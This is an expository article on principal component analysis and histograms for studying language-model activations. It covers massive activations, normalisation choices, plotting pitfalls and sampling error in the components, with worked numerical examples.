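# Surveying neural network activations with principal components and histograms

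## Activations, principal components and histograms

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces a large set of correlated measurements with a few new variables that keep as much of the variation in the data as possible. Pearson described it in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) point out in their review, *Principal component analysis*, the method was usable only on very small datasets until electronic computers became available.

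Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, produce data that suit the method. For every input, a network computes long lists of numbers on the way to its output. A quick way to start studying these lists is to run PCA on a large sample of them, plot the sample along one or two of the new variables, and count the values in histograms. As early as 1991, Elman applied PCA to the internal states of a small network that processed a sentence one word at a time, and traced the path of those states from word to word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this work in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks.

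### Inside a language model

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the network computes at one point inside it for one input. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation for each token.

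Most current language models are transformers. A transformer begins by looking up each token in a table, which supplies a starting vector, the token's embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of blocks (many authors call these layers too). Every block contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither module replaces the vector. Each adds its own output to it, and this running total is the residual stream, a view of the transformer that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) and their *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the residual stream h after block ℓ is

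h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of block ℓ + MLP output of block ℓ.

Applying the formula repeatedly, back to the first block, gives the embedding plus the outputs of all modules so far. An activation from block 20 therefore still contains the original embedding, unless some module has cancelled it.

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, a post for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, records activations at six points in every block of the language models GPT-2 and LLaMa. It takes the outputs of the attention module and the MLP, the outputs of the rescaling step before each, and the residual stream after each addition.

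Activations are hard to survey because they contain so many numbers. Each activation typically has between 768 and 12,288 coordinates, according to Northeastern's *Week 4*, a university course page on the subject. In the ICLR Blogposts survey, the LLaMa model's activations have 4,096 coordinates each. A single passage of text produced 90,068 activations in the attention modules and MLPs of the model's middle blocks alone, or about 369 million numbers. The survey used 64 passages.

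Looking at a few coordinates does not help much either. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates, so rotating the axes could preserve the computation. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything by itself. We need a small number of directions through the whole space and a rule for choosing them.

### Principal components

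PCA's rule is to choose the directions in which the data spread out most. Put n activations with d coordinates each into a table X with n rows and d columns. First subtract from every column its own mean, which moves the centre of the cloud of points to the origin. Then form the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table:

C = XᵀX / (n − 1).

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each coordinate, which is the average squared distance from the mean (dividing by n − 1 instead of n). The entry in row i and column j is positive if coordinates i and j tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

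Now take any direction, as a vector v of length 1. The variance of the data along v is vᵀCv, and the task is to make this as large as possible while keeping the length of v fixed. Calculus (a Lagrange multiplier, for those who know the term) turns the task into the equation

Cv = λv.

A vector v that satisfies Cv = λv is an eigenvector of C. Multiplying it by C scales it by its eigenvalue λ without changing its direction. If v has unit length, the variance along it is vᵀCv = λ, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance, called the first principal component, or PC1. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to PC1, and it is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue. This can continue until there are d components, one for each dimension.

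Two more quantities come with each component. The score of an activation x on component k is its coordinate along that component, measured from the mean:

score = (x − mean) · v(k).

The variance share of component k is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all d eigenvalues. That sum equals the total variance of the original coordinates, because rotating the axes redistributes the variance among them without changing the total.

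Jolliffe and Cadima reserve "principal component" for the new variable, the column of scores, and complain about its use for the eigenvector. In work on neural networks, the term often means the eigenvector, in which case "PC1" is a direction. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) divides by n when computing the covariance, where others divide by n − 1. This multiplies every eigenvalue by the same number and doesn't change the directions or their shares of the variance.

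In practice, software often skips the covariance matrix and works on the centred table directly, through the singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD writes any table as a product of three simpler ones,

X = UΣVᵀ,

where the columns of U and V are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and Σ has non-negative numbers σ, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this into the formula for C shows that the columns of V are the principal components and that λ = σ²/(n − 1). Agron (2026) gives the geometric picture in *Singular Value Decomposition*: if one thinks of the data cloud as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, the principal components are its axes and the singular values fix their relative lengths.

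The data do not fully determine the principal components. An axis of the ellipsoid has no preferred end, so the sign of a component is arbitrary, and two programs can print mirror images of the same plot. If two eigenvalues are equal, the ellipsoid's cross-section in the plane of their axes is a circle. Any two perpendicular directions in that plane can then serve as the components, so the pair that the software returns has no special meaning.

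### An example by hand

Suppose that a network has only two coordinates, and that five inputs give the activations (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). Both columns already have mean zero. Each has a sum of squares of 20, and the products of the two coordinates sum to 16, so dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives the covariance matrix

C = [[5, 4], [4, 5]].

The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix solve (5 − λ)² − 16 = 0, which gives λ = 9 and λ = 1. Their eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the two diagonals of the plane. PC1 accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the variance. The SVD gives the same eigenvalues. The singular values of the five-row table are 6 and 2, and dividing their squares by 4, one less than the number of rows, gives 36/4 = 9 and 4/4 = 1.

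A computer can find PC1 without solving any equations by starting with almost any vector and repeatedly multiplying it by C. Starting from (1, 0) gives (5, 4), then (41, 40), then (365, 364), each pointing closer to the diagonal than the last. Agron describes this procedure, called the power method, as the way to handle tables far too large to solve directly.

Suppose a sixth input has the activation (3, 1). Its score is (3 + 1)/√2, about 2.83, on PC1 and (3 − 1)/√2, about 1.41, on PC2. The squares of the scores, 8 and 2, add up to 10, the squared length of the original vector, so the change of axes loses nothing. Dropping PC2 loses some information because it moves the point from (3, 1) to (2, 2), the nearest point on the PC1 line. PC1 accounts for 80% of this activation's squared length, less than the 90% for the data as a whole. The variance share is calculated over the whole sample, and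 single activations can differ from it considerably.

A component's share of the variance also depends on the number of dimensions. If the variance were spread evenly, each component would have 50% of it in two dimensions and about 0.02% in 4,096 dimensions. A component with 5% of the variance in 4,096 dimensions therefore has far more than an even share, although a plot along it leaves out the other 95%.

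PCA works well on a dataset from Jolliffe and Cadima, which has nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. PC1 carried 78.8% of the variance and gave all nine measurements the same sign, so it measured overall size. PC2 carried 16.7% and gave the three length measurements the opposite sign to the six height and width measurements, so it measured an aspect of shape. Plotting the teeth on these two components showed a compact group and a looser one, probably different species. The components were easy to interpret because every column of the data was a named measurement. The columns of residual-stream activations have no names, so interpreting a component requires looking at which inputs score high and low on it.

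### Histograms

A histogram summarises a list of numbers by dividing the number line into intervals of equal width, called bins, and counting the numbers in each. A two-dimensional histogram does the same for pairs of numbers, such as each activation's scores on PC1 and PC2, by dividing the plane into small cells and showing the count in each as a shade or colour. With millions of activations, this is often the only readable option, because the dots in a plot with one dot per activation would overlap too much to tell apart.

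To make a histogram of activations, one must first choose which numbers to count. A pooled histogram counts every coordinate of every activation, n times d numbers in all. A single-direction histogram counts only the n scores along one direction, usually a principal component. Both can take many shapes, and they can look quite different even for the same data.

A pooled histogram shows how often values of each size occur inside a network, but not which values occur together. The covariance matrix, and therefore every principal component, depends on that missing information. Pooling the five activations from the example gives ten numbers, two each of −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, so the histogram has five equal bars. The activations' scores on PC1 are −4.24, 0, 0, 0 and 4.24, which give a tall bar in the middle and one outlier on each side. Reversing the sign of the second coordinate in all five activations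 leaves the pooled histogram unchanged but rotates PC1 by 90 degrees, from the direction (1, 1) to the direction (1, −1).

### Directions and concepts

People mostly run these surveys hoping that some of the directions represent concepts. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes a concept, such as the truth of a statement or the sentiment of a review, as a direction in activation space. Inputs with some property differ from inputs without it along that concept direction, and the simplest estimate of the direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations. In an exercise from the Northeastern course, students run 20 to 30 puns and as many ordinary sentences through a model, then subtract one group's average from the other's to get a "pun direction". PCA uses no labels, so puns and other sentences separate along PC1 only if the difference between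 them is among the largest in the sample. Barez and colleagues judge the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list a fair number of counterexamples.

Superposition is the further hypothesis that a network encodes more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by giving them directions that are only roughly perpendicular. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three that are 120 degrees apart. An activation of length 1 along any one of these three then has a coordinate of −0.5 along each of the other two. PCA returns at most one direction per dimension, all perpendicular, so it cannot produce a full list of concepts whose directions overlap like this.

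A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations to predict a property, usually from a weighted sum of the coordinates. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Low accuracy is harder to interpret because, as *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues, under superposition a concept can be part of a linear mixture even when no linear readout can recover it.

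A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations. It turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then adds up the learned directions that correspond to the non-zero entries. An SAE can therefore use many more than d directions, and they need not be perpendicular, which is why SAEs became the standard tool for separating features in superposition. The results have been mixed, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that SAEs often do worse than simpler linear methods.

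### The choices in a survey

PCA is nearly automatic once the data table is fixed. Researchers exercise most of their judgement before and after running it. The ICLR Blogposts survey is a convenient example because its researchers explain what they did at each stage.

They ran passages from a collection of pre-1919 books through the two models. For most plots they left out the first token of each passage, where a few extremely large values, called massive activations, would have hidden everything else. For their plots of the whole stack of layers, they scaled every activation to length 1, since otherwise the longer vectors of the late layers obscured all other variation. They also skipped centring to keep the origin in place, so their components are not quite those of the textbook definition.

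For their study of token positions, they kept six principal components and plotted every pair, which made 15 plots. Many researchers would have plotted only PC1 and PC2.

There were too many points to draw, so in several figures the researchers fitted PCA to all the activations but plotted only averages over passages or over token positions. This made the figures legible, but the share of variance explained by each component applies to the full set of activations, not to the plotted averages. A two-dimensional histogram would have kept the individual activations but lost the colours that distinguished the layers.

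Colouring the points is already part of the last choice, interpretation. The researchers coloured attention outputs blue and MLP outputs red, and in the middle blocks of both models the two occupied clearly separate regions. PCA computed the positions without using the module labels, and the pattern became visible because the researchers coloured the points by module. Colouring the same points by passage would have led to a different question.

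## How the choice of tokens and scaling changes the components

Principal components depend on which activations the researcher includes and in what units. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured PC1's share of the variance in a middle layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using Wikipedia text split into pieces of different lengths. PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance with pieces of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with 2,049 tokens. Longer pieces contain a smaller proportion of a few very unusual tokens, and those tokens largely determined PC1.

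### Massive activations and attention sinks

In most language models, a few tokens of every text have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they are hundreds or even thousands of times the level of other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how they arise in the Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). The MLPs of one or two early blocks add the huge values. Later modules typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the values stay in the residual stream until one of the last blocks adds nearly the same values with the opposite sign. A survey of the middle layers therefore includes massive activations at full size.

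Whether a token acquires massive activations depends much more on its position than on its meaning. In seven models, Sun and colleagues put every token of the vocabulary at the start of a text, and over 98% of them acquired massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention modules apply the same transformation to it in every text. This turns it toward a direction that the MLP amplifies strongly. Full stops and line breaks can also acquire massive activations, because in early blocks they attend mostly to themselves. The affected coordinates all depend on the same direction, so they rise together in nearly fixed ratios. The tokens with massive activations therefore lie close to a single line through activation space, and one principal component can capture nearly all of their displacement.

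Tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks. An attention module consists of several heads, each of which spreads a total weight of 1 over the current token and the earlier ones. A sink receives a large part of this weight regardless of its meaning. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) interpret sinks as a way of switching a head off, since the start token contributes almost nothing to the output of a head that attends to it. Massive activations make the sinks easy to find because every module rescales its input to a fixed length before using it, which leaves a massive token consisting almost entirely of its few huge coordinates. All massive tokens are then nearly identical, even if they began as different words.

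### How a few tokens capture PC1

Take a large sample of tokens, and suppose that a fraction p of them lie a distance M away from the rest along one direction but are otherwise ordinary. The displacement is M for these tokens and 0 for the others, so its mean is pM. Its variance is

p(M − pM)² + (1 − p)(pM)² = p(1 − p)M².

Let p be 0.001, one token in a thousand, and let all other variance, summed over every direction, total 1,000. An ordinary activation then lies about 32 from the mean. If M is 1,000, the displaced tokens add 999 to the variance, and PC1 has about half of the total. If M is 3,000, they add 8,991, and PC1 has about 90%. The distance enters as a square, which is how such rare tokens can outweigh everything else. (The factor p(1 − p) applies to any two groups, so the balance of classes in a sample can also move a concept up or down the list of components.)

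This formula fits the Pythia-160M figures rather well. If each piece of text contains the same number of massive tokens, p is inversely proportional to the length of the pieces. At 128 tokens, PC1 had 7.1 times as much variance as all other directions together. Dividing this ratio by 4 for pieces of 512 tokens and by 16 for pieces of 2,049 gives 1.8 and 0.44. The measured ratios were 2.0 and 0.49.

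M depends on details of training that have little to do with how good the model is. Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard design. Adding a rescaling step at the output of each module reduced it to 520, with slightly better predictions and almost as many sinks. Turning off weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, raised it to 12,275, with slightly worse predictions. If nothing else changed, the rescaling step would divide the variance from massive tokens by about 54, and turning off weight decay would multiply it by about 10. So two models that predict text about equally well can have very different first components. However, some redesigns don't remove massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a model that read its output from a second, protected channel, and they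 remained.

### PC1 in ten models

Delisle and Tan examined ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They ran Wikipedia text through each model in pieces of at most 128 tokens and took the residual stream after the middle block. PC1's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. It was 97% in GPT-2.

PC1's share of the variance depends heavily on the layer. In Pythia-160M, it is 5% in the embeddings, 59% after block 2 (counting from 0), about 93% after blocks 3 to 5, and 45% after block 10. In untrained copies it is about 4% to 5% throughout, so the dominant component comes from training. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar change at layer 11 of Evo, a DNA model, and recommends taking activations from layer 10 instead. A single component can also dominate in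 image models. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 had 96% of the variance in DINOv2, which processes pictures in small patches, but only about 4% in a version with extra tokens that take over the role of the outlying patches.

A dominant PC1 makes almost any compressed description of the activations look good. The usual score is the fraction of the variance that a reconstruction leaves unexplained. If w is PC1's variance share, then

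total error = w × (error along PC1) + (1 − w) × (error outside PC1),

where each error on the right is a fraction of the variance in its own part. Delisle and Tan's SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, which makes the first term negligible. The error outside PC1 is then about 1/(1 − w) times the total error, an approximation that held to within 0.2%. The factor was 3.3 for Gemma-2-9B and 32 for GPT-2. For Qwen-2.5-7B it was about 890: SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. A plot has the same weakness. One could truthfully label a plot of GPT-2's activations on PC1 and PC2 "97% of variance explained", although it would leave out most of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another.

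PC1 also made the SAEs unstable. Delisle and Tan ranked each SAE's learned directions by how much worse the language model predicted text without them. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 directions picked at random. This happens because two directions that tilt away from PC1 on opposite sides can add up to a multiple of PC1 whatever the angle, so separate training runs learn different pairs. Removing one direction of a pair leaves the other's tilt uncancelled and makes the model's predictions much worse, so these arbitrary directions rank near the top. When the researchers removed PC1 before training and added it back afterwards, the proportion of top-50 directions with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the models with this problem.

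### Leaving tokens out

The simplest remedy is to drop the first token of each text. Delisle and Tan refitted PCA after doing this, and again after also dropping special tokens (markers such as the start token that some models' software places before every text). The table gives PC1's share of the variance in each case.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
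|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping the first position fixes the outlier problem in GPT-2 but does almost nothing in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it works only if the software has added a start token. Without one, PC1 still explains 91% of the variance after the first position is removed, presumably because later tokens, such as full stops, also have massive activations. Dropping the first position is therefore not a reliable way to remove outliers.

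One can filter out massive tokens by vector length without knowing where they are. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed every activation more than five times as long as the median. This took out 0.8% of the tokens and lowered PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cutoff has to suit the layer, though. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing, and PC1's share stayed at 75%.

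Unlike rescaling, leaving tokens out preserves the geometry of the remaining ones exactly, in the original units. However, the survey then omits the tokens responsible for the attention sinks, and a description fitted without those tokens can fail badly on them. When Delisle and Tan trained an SAE for GPT-2 on filtered activations and tested it on all tokens, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, worse than using the mean for every token.

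### Centring and dominant coordinates

Centring barely reduces the effect of massive activations. If a fraction p of tokens lies at distance M from the origin, those tokens add pM² to the average squared length without centring and p(1 − p)M² to the variance with it. When p is 0.001, the second amount is only 0.1% smaller.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved the general result for uncentred data. If one token has squared length L² and the other tokens' squared lengths add up to R, the first direction accounts for at least L²/(L² + R) of the total squared length. They observed this pattern in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, and tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B by deleting what the first block's MLP adds to the start token. The start token was then at most twice as long as the others, and the activations no longer collapsed onto one direction. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance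 differently, with a start token that is long from the beginning and other tokens that get shorter.

Centring removes an offset that all activations share. If we add (10, −10) to each of the five activations from the worked example, (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0), and then centre them, PC1 is still (1, 1)/√2 with 90% of the variance. Without centring, the first direction is (1, −1)/√2, along which the points vary least. It accounts for about 97% of the sum of squares, nearly all of it from the offset. Uncentred components can still be useful when the origin has a meaning. For example, when the output of an attention module or MLP is at the origin, the module adds nothing to the residual stream.

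According to Delisle and Tan, Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity of embeddings that language models compute for words in context. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose that vectors have 768 coordinates, of which 767 are 1 or −1 at random and the last is always 50. Two unrelated vectors then have a similarity of about 2,500/(2,500 + 767), or 0.77, because of a coordinate that carries no information. Researchers call this concentration around one direction anisotropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure it as the largest squared singular value of the uncentred table divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, and cite work from 2023 that found values above 0.9 in middle layers.

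High anisotropy can therefore have two different causes. Centring removes a coordinate that is 50 in every vector, because it has no variance, but barely changes one that is 3,000 in one vector out of a thousand. The two causes can occur together. Delisle and Tan found that the centred PC1 in Pythia-1.4B was nearly parallel to the mean activation, with a cosine of 0.949. The massive tokens probably shift the mean toward their own direction.

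### Unit length

Dividing every activation by its length puts them all on a sphere of radius 1. Two points on this sphere are at most 2 apart, so if a fraction p of the tokens are massive, they can add at most 4p(1 − p) to the variance, or about 0.004 when p is 0.001. This is negligible unless the other activations all point in nearly the same direction. The model's own rescaling has much the same effect. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 64% of the variance after the last block but only 6% after the final rescaling step.

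Scaling every activation to the same length suits questions about what information the modules can use, since they receive the residual stream only after a similar rescaling. It keeps the angles between activations but removes all differences in length, including any that reflect a property of the text. It also gives very short activations, which may be mostly noise, the same weight as long ones.

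Even without massive tokens at the start of a text, PC1 can mostly reflect the lengths of the activations. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) recorded Gemma 3 4B's activations at the last token of each of 85 prompts containing contradictions, paradoxes, puzzles without a settled answer, and coherent statements for comparison. At layer 12, PC1 explained 92.2% of the variance, and its scores had a correlation of 0.99995 with the lengths of the activations. After Lee scaled the activations to unit length and refitted PCA, PC1 explained 26.1%. The original plot mostly showed activation length, so a researcher who had seen paradoxes at one end could easily have misread it.

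The check takes a few lines of code: correlate the PC1 scores with vector length, ignoring the sign, then refit on unit vectors. The correlation has a simple explanation. If the mean activation m is long compared with a deviation δ from it, then

|m + δ| ≈ |m| + (δ · m)/|m|.

Length is thus approximately a constant plus the score along the mean's direction, so a PC1 parallel to the mean must correlate strongly with it. The component may still be meaningful, because a property of the text might affect length. A few massive tokens can also produce a high correlation on their own, even if length and PC1 are unrelated among ordinary tokens. Delisle and Tan found a correlation of about 0.9998 in Pythia-1.4B, and almost the same without the first position. But that model also has massive tokens at other positions, so its ordinary tokens may behave differently. Repeating the check after filtering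 tokens by length would be better.

### Standardising and whitening

Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so each has variance 1. Statisticians do this when the columns of a table have different units, such as centimetres and grams. It would also shrink a massive component. Suppose k coordinates become massive together in fixed ratios, and the massive tokens account for nearly all their variance. After standardising, these coordinates form a component with variance k out of a total of d, for example 3 out of 4,096. Ordinary variation in the same k coordinates shrinks to almost nothing, while small variations in low-variance coordinates grow.

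The effect of standardising also depends on the choice of axes. In the worked example, both coordinates have variance 5, so standardising changes only the overall scale, and PC1 still explains 90% of the variance. Turning the axes by 45 degrees leaves the points where they are, but the coordinates now have variances 9 and 1 and no correlation. Standardising then makes both variances 1, so no direction stands out. This is awkward for the residual stream, whose axes have no special role in the computation. Massive activations are a partial exception, since they occur in particular coordinates. Delisle and Tan use the term "coordinate normalisation" for a different operation, which subtracts from each token the average of its own coordinates and then scales the token to unit length.

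Whitening goes further by dividing the score on each principal component by the square root of that component's eigenvalue, which gives every component variance 1. In the example, (3, 3) is three times as far from the centre as (1, −1), but after whitening the two are equally far. Whitening is reversible, so it loses no information, but it removes the ranking of components by variance. A second PCA on fully whitened data would return arbitrary directions. Whitening also magnifies the smallest components, which may be noise.

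In practice, researchers often soften whitening by adding a small constant to each eigenvalue. Delisle and Tan used one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. For SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by 39.4%, and removing PC1 reduced it by 37.6%. The two results are probably similar because softened whitening mainly shrinks PC1. The 3,583 components after PC1 share about 0.1% of the variance, so nearly all of their eigenvalues are far below the added constant, and softened whitening divides these components by almost the same number.

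### Removing PC1

One can also subtract PC1 directly, replacing each centred activation x with x − (v · x)v, where v is the unit vector along PC1. The old PC2 then becomes the first component. In Pythia-160M after block 4, PC2 has 0.74% of the original variance and 11% of the variance that remains after PC1 is removed. The subtraction doesn't change the part of any token's activation that is orthogonal to v, whether the token is massive or ordinary.

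Removing PC1 seems to lose little information about the content of a text. Delisle and Tan trained probes on eight models to classify texts by sentiment, topic or emotion. Accuracy averaged 79% to 86% with the full activations and changed by less than 0.2 percentage points without PC1. With PC1 alone, it was 38% to 40%.

PC1 is nevertheless important to the model's computation. Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 score with the overall average while the model was running. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the prediction loss (lower is better) rose from 2.58 to 8.44, while doing the same along random directions left it at about 2.59. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61, but it stayed at 2.60 when they gave each token the average score for its position. This suggests that PC1 in Llama carries almost nothing the model needs beyond a token's position. In Qwen, using the position averages still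 left the loss at 4.44, as one might expect if massive tokens appear at different positions in different texts. Removing PC1 from a table for plotting doesn't affect the model, but the plot should still come with a note of what PC1 contained.

### Averaging before the fit

Researchers sometimes average activations over the tokens of each text and fit PCA to the averages, so that each text is one point. A first token at distance M shifts the average of a text with T tokens by M/T. If all texts have the same length, the shift is the same for all of them and centring removes it. Otherwise the shift varies with text length. With M at 3,000, it differs by 15 between a 100-token text and a 200-token text. The ordinary variation between tokens, about 32 in the earlier example, shrinks to about 3 in the average of 100 tokens if they vary independently, so text length could easily become PC1.

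Averaging over texts leaves one point per token position and makes the first token distort the components more. Its point stays at the full distance M from the others, while the variation among the others shrinks. For its plots of token positions, the ICLR Blogposts article averaged over both texts and layers before fitting the components. It could keep the first token because it used unit vectors.

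Either kind of average discards the variation within the groups, which can be most of the total. The variance share that the software prints is a share of the variance among the averages only. If the averages of texts retain 10% of the variance among tokens, a PC1 that explains half of the variance among those averages explains 5% of the variance among tokens.

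## Which components to plot against each other

Most PCA plots show PC1 against PC2. This is a sensible first plot because it keeps more of the variance than any other two-dimensional projection, but it can still miss what the researcher is looking for. Nguyen and Holmes (2019), in *Ten quick tips for effective dimensionality reduction*, warn that the strongest pattern is sometimes a nuisance and that the interesting variation is then in later components. In activations, common nuisances of this kind are tokens with extremely large values and differences in vector length. Nguyen and Holmes suggest plotting several combinations, such as PC2 against PC4 and PC3 against PC5.

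The thorough version is a pair grid, which plots every component against every other. For k components it has k(k − 1)/2 panels, or 45 for ten components. The single-direction histograms can go along the diagonal. All this assumes that the points have no order, as when each activation comes from a different text. (Points that follow one another, such as successive token positions, can trace regular figures called Lissajous curves even in random data.)

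### Uncorrelated scores

The scores on two different components always have zero correlation in the sample that produced the components. But unless the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, the scores are generally not independent, meaning that we can learn something about one score from the other.

*Empirical Orthogonal Functions* (Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues, 2009), a review of PCA in climate science, gives a simple example of two variables that are uncorrelated but not independent. Let a be a normal variable with mean 0, and let b = a². The correlation between a and b is zero because positive and negative values of a cancel out, yet a determines b exactly, and a plot of b against a is a parabola. Sea surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific show a similar pattern. Strong El Niño and La Niña events lie at opposite ends of PC1, but both have high scores on PC2.

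Plotting PC1 against PC2 can reveal such a relationship, while separate histograms can't because each shows only one score. If there are too many pairs to inspect by eye, a computer can correlate the squares of the two scores, or one score with the square of the other. These correlations are close to zero for independent scores, whereas a² and b in the example have a correlation of 1. Mutual information, which is zero only for independent variables, detects more kinds of dependence but needs more data to estimate.

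### The scale of the axes

Plotting software usually stretches each axis to fill the frame. If PC1 has a variance of 100 and PC2 has a variance of 1, the cloud of points is ten times as long as it is wide, but a square plot makes it look round. This has the same effect as whitening the two components, so a gap along PC2 looks as large as a gap ten times its size along PC1.

Nguyen and Holmes demonstrate the problem with two simulated clusters. When the plot has the wrong proportions, the points seem to form an upper and a lower group, which do not match the real clusters. The real clusters become visible when the plot's proportions match the spread of the data.

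Giving one unit the same length on both axes shows the components' relative sizes correctly, and most plotting software has a single setting for this. If PC2 then shrinks to almost nothing, its spread is that small compared with PC1's. A separate panel of PC2 against PC3, with its own scale, can show the detail. Labeling each axis with its component's share of the variance helps the reader compare panels.

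### A circle behind a stronger direction

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a position on a circle of radius 2. Text length, which is unrelated to the time of day, varies along a direction perpendicular to the circle's plane, with a variance of 8. A point at angle θ on the circle has coordinates 2 cos θ and 2 sin θ, so if the angles are evenly spread, each coordinate has variance 2²/2 = 2. PC1 is then the text-length direction, with 8/12, or 67%, of the variance. The circle lies in the plane of PC2 and PC3, which have about 17% each.

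The default plot keeps 83% of the variance and doesn't show a circle. It views the circle edge-on, so the points form a band between −2 and 2 on PC2, most crowded along its two edges. To see why they crowd there, write x = r cos θ. Two angles lead to every value of x, and x changes slowly with θ near the ends of its range. Dividing the density of the two angles, 2/(2π), by the rate of change, r|sin θ|, gives the density of x:

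1/(π√(r² − x²)).

The density is lowest in the middle, at 1/(πr), and grows without limit towards −r and r. In a histogram with 20 bins, each of the two end bins holds about 14% of the points, and each of the two middle bins holds about 3%. A little noise would turn the spikes at the ends into two rounded humps. A reader could reasonably conclude from this histogram that the data contain two classes. If PC2 happened to run from midnight to noon, colouring the points by "day" and "night" might even seem to confirm this, because it would separate the two humps quite well.

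Of the three panels in the grid, only PC2 against PC3 shows the circle. Since x² + y² = r² on a circle, a numerical check is whether the squares of the PC2 and PC3 scores have a correlation of −1. Histograms of projections at different angles within the plane can also distinguish a circle from two compact classes. A circle gives the same two-peaked histogram at every angle, while two compact classes merge into one peak when the projection is onto a direction perpendicular to the line joining them.

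*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports circular arrangements in real language models, including one for the days of the week. The circles were usually clearest in PC2 and PC3. PC1 measured how strongly the feature was present. That strength also affected the circle's radius, so the overall shape was closer to a cone, which looks like a wedge from the side.

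A pair grid is also limited, because it shows the data only along the principal components. If the text-length direction in the example also had a variance of 2, PCA could return any three perpendicular directions in that space. The circle might then appear as an ellipse in all three panels.

### Components with nearly equal eigenvalues

When PC2 and PC3 explain exactly the same amount of variance, PCA may return any rotation of the two axes. A circle looks the same under any rotation, but the choice matters more when the researcher wants to interpret each component separately. For example, if sentiment and formality vary equally along perpendicular directions, PCA may return the diagonals between them, each of which mixes the two concepts equally.

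Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly equal, but a finite sample may not be able to tell them apart. Climate scientists use a rule of thumb that North and colleagues published in 1982. With N independent samples, the typical error of an eigenvalue λ is about

λ√(2/N).

With N = 1,000 samples, eigenvalues of 5.0 and 4.9 each have an error of about 0.22, more than twice the gap between them. In another set of 1,000 samples, the two components could easily swap places or rotate within their plane. Their signs could also flip, although that can happen to any component. The two error ranges would stop overlapping at about 20,000 independent samples.

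The directions are even harder to pin down than the eigenvalues. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, derive how far two components mix. If ρ is the smaller eigenvalue divided by the larger, the typical error angle in the plane of the two components is, in radians,

√(ρ/N) / (1 − ρ).

For eigenvalues of 5.0 and 2.5 and N = 1,000, the typical angular error is about 2.6 degrees. For 5.0 and 4.9, the formula gives 1.6 radians, which is far too large for its small-angle approximation to hold, so the sample gives almost no information about the individual directions. Even with 20,000 samples, the typical error for this second pair is about 20 degrees. Later components tend to be less certain than PC1 because they can mix with neighbours on both sides.

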